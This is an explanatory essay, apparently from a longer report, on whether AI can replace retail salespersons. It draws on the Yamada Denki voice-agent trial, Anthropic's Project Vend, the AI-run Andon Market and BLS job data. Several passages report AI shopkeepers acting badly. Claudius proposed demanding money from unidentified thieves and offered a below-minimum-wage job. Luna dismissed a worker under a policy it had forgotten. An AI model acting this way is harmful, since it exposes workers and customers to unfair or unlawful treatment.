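Machines come closest to doing a salesperson's job when the work is conversation. OpenAI's *How avatarin built a 24/7 retail agent with GPT‑Realtime* (2026) describes a two-week public trial of an AI agent on the online store of Yamada Denki, a Japanese appliance retailer. The Japanese company avatarin built the agent on OpenAI's speech model. Shoppers can speak or type to it in several languages, and it helps them choose what to buy. About 30,000 people used it during the trial.

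The agent does much of what a good salesperson does in conversation. It looks up product data, asks follow-up questions and adapts when shoppers change their minds. A seller needs to find out different things for different kinds of product, so avatarin built Yamada Denki's sales knowledge into the agent's instructions. The company's chief executive gives the example of a family of four that needs a refrigerator but has a small kitchen.

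Each conversation ended with a short voice survey, and 92% of the responses were positive. Some customers called the agent "easier to talk to than an actual sales associate". However, OpenAI sells the model and has a strong incentive to make the trial look good. It does not report how many of the 30,000 people answered the survey, and anyone who gave up partway through the conversation may never have reached it.

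The account also has no figures for sales, returned goods or running costs. A customer who enjoys the conversation can still buy nothing or buy the wrong refrigerator. To show that the agent sells better than a person, Yamada Denki would have to randomly assign similar shoppers to the agent or to its staff, then compare what they bought, what they returned and what each sale cost.

Appliances probably suit such an agent well, because customers choose them largely by size, features and price. But furniture, electronics and appliance retailers together employed only 7% of US retail salespersons in 2023, while clothing, shoe and jewelry shops employed 18%. A customer in a clothes shop may want to know whether a jacket fits across the shoulders, which is harder to answer from product data.

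### Running a shop

Two experiments have put AI in charge of an entire business. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop, at first little more than a fridge, in its San Francisco office. The AI shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase, with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item and had a web browser for comparing suppliers. The business grew to three cities and largely stopped having weeks with a loss. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

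The AI shopkeeper was still too lenient with customers. Anthropic added a second AI agent as chief executive, partly to stop the discounts, and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

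That is a serious fault in a salesperson, since O*NET lists negotiation among the job's skills. Most of Anthropic's customers were colleagues, some of whom were trying to trick the system, so it might have had an easier time in an ordinary shop. But some ordinary shoppers haggle too, and others would hear that it worked. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested the system in their newsroom, it gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

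Claudius also handled theft badly. When an employee reported that people were taking things without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand money, though nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals. The models used in that phase are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well bargain harder.

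In 2026 Andon Labs, the start-up that had built the equipment for Project Vend, rented a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 to run it at a profit. Luna found painters and contractors, and advertised for staff and interviewed them. It also chose the stock and set the prices at the shop, which was called Andon Market.

The AI, Luna, took over much of the manager's job, but the staff did most of what O*NET lists for a salesperson. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) explains that Luna could not put goods on shelves, open the shop or guard against shoplifters. Luna had hired two full-time workers for the shop, though Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs is their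 formal employer and guarantees their pay.

Luna did handle the sale itself, but not very well. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter for the news site SFGate who wanted to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda. The clerk at the counter couldn't sell it directly and told the reporter to pick up a telephone and speak to Luna. Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. They cleared that up and the purchase went through, but the reporter thought buying from the clerk would have been quicker.

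The shop also lost money, about $13,000 early on. By September its original $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The shop paid that cost on top of its clerks' wages.

The reporter found a jumble of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers, and no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Even an excellent salesperson would struggle to sell that stock. Choosing stock is mainly a buyer's or manager's job, so the losses are better evidence about Luna as a manager than as a salesperson.

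Luna also had memory problems. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its mistakes with the staff schedule closed the shop for three days. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

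One clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that had a checklist. The magazine also reported that an employee considered Luna a "decent manager" and flexible when people needed time off.

### Shelves and laundry

Neither Project Vend nor Andon Market tested robots. Luna had a telephone, a credit card and photographs of the shop floor, but no robot body. People stacked the shelves because a language model can't do that without a robot, so we can learn very little from this about what a good robot could do.

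In the photographs, Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. A clerk can ignore such a request, but a robot acting on the same mistake might try to pull the cover out of the floor.

Some robots already do narrow jobs in shops. Convenience stores in Japan have used them to refill drinks fridges, with a remote human operator taking over when something goes wrong. These robots don't meet the survey's definition because they need that help. Bottles and cans are also among the easier things to handle, since they are rigid and come in a few standard shapes.

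Clothes are much harder for robots to handle. The experts surveyed in 2016 forecast that machines would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee in 5.6 years, around the start of 2022, though they gave a 25% chance that it would take until after 2030.

Robotics companies have since shown robots folding clothes. A video of a neatly folded shirt is not enough to establish that the milestone has been met, because the milestone depends on both speed and quality. Checking this would require timing a robot and a shop worker on the same mixed pile of clothes and comparing how well they folded it. The milestone could also have been met without anyone building the robot, and regardless of what it would cost.

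Even a robot that passed this test could do only a small part of a shop's physical work. In O*NET's survey of the occupation, 43% of respondents said they spent more than half their time walking or running, and 55% said they worked at about arm's length from other people. A shop robot would have to find a shoe in the stockroom, carry it back past a child, and perhaps help a customer try it on. Doing that for less than about $17 an hour is much harder than folding at a table.

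### What shoppers want

The survey set aside the advantage of simply being human, so it matters why a shopper prefers a person to a machine. The SFGate reporter's complaint counts against the machine because it was about speed, not a wish for human company.

Some people seem to prefer a machine because they don't have to deal with a person. Yamada Denki's customers liked being able to repeat a question without feeling stressed, and OpenAI reports that they could talk frankly about their budgets without feeling pressure to buy. Human salespeople may find this hard to match, especially if they earn commission.

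Visitors to Andon Market were less sure, and Axios summed up the mood as "Confusion meets curiosity." Part of the attendants' work was to make the place feel human. In *Where do associates fit in an AI world?*, Wassel (2026) reports experts' view that shoppers now arrive better informed than ever, but that staff still need to support or build on what shoppers have learned from AI. On this view, many customers want help from both AI and staff, and turn to AI first.

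These groups of shoppers are hard to compare. People who chose to talk to an AI on a website were probably open to the idea, while people who walked into Andon Market had to deal with Luna to pay. We can't infer from the 92% approval in Japan how customers would react if a department store replaced its staff with the same agent.

### Jobs in shops

Whether shops replace people depends on adoption, and so far there is little sign that US salespersons are being replaced. The latest figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*, last updated in August 2026. The 2018 column comes from an earlier set of the Bureau's projections.

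| Occupation | Jobs in 2018 | Jobs in 2025 | Projected for 2035 | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salespersons | 4,510,900 | 3,998,100 | 3,984,100 | −0.3% |
| Cashiers | 3,648,500 | 3,106,300 | 2,905,700 | −6.5% |

The number of salespersons fell by about 11% between 2018 and 2025. In its earlier projections, the agency expected a loss of 101,900 jobs over ten years, but the actual loss was five times that in seven years. The period includes the pandemic, which closed many shops and pushed customers online.

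AI shopping assistants can't have caused much of this. The agency's older profile gives 3.81 million salespersons for 2023, fewer than the figure for 2025. The two figures come from different editions and may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that the fall ended before such assistants became common.

Online shopping is a better explanation. Its share of US retail sales had already risen from 3.6% to 9.9% in the decade from 2008. An online order needs no salesperson, but someone has to pack and deliver it. In its latest *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects online shopping to keep limiting employment in shops, while jobs in transport and warehousing grow by 3.1%. It expects retail trade as a whole to lose about 27,500 jobs by 2035.

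The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects online shopping and AI tools together to keep reducing jobs in sales occupations, a broad group that it projects will shrink by 1.4%, but it doesn't separate the two effects. A year earlier, it had projected a fall of 1.2% in retail trade and blamed automation and consolidation as well as online shopping (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025). The new figure for retail trade is 0.2%.

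Salespersons may be keeping their jobs more often than cashiers because they do so many different tasks. The older profile suggests that shops under pressure to cut costs may prefer workers who can help customers, run the till and restock shelves, and that physical shops may put more emphasis on service to compete with websites. Some retailers are adding AI without removing staff. Wassel describes chains putting chatbots in their apps while their employees build on what customers have already found out.

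None of these projections tests the 2031 forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past, and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress becomes much faster. Even if nearly four million people still do the job in 2035, as the bureau projects, machines might have been able to do it since 2031.
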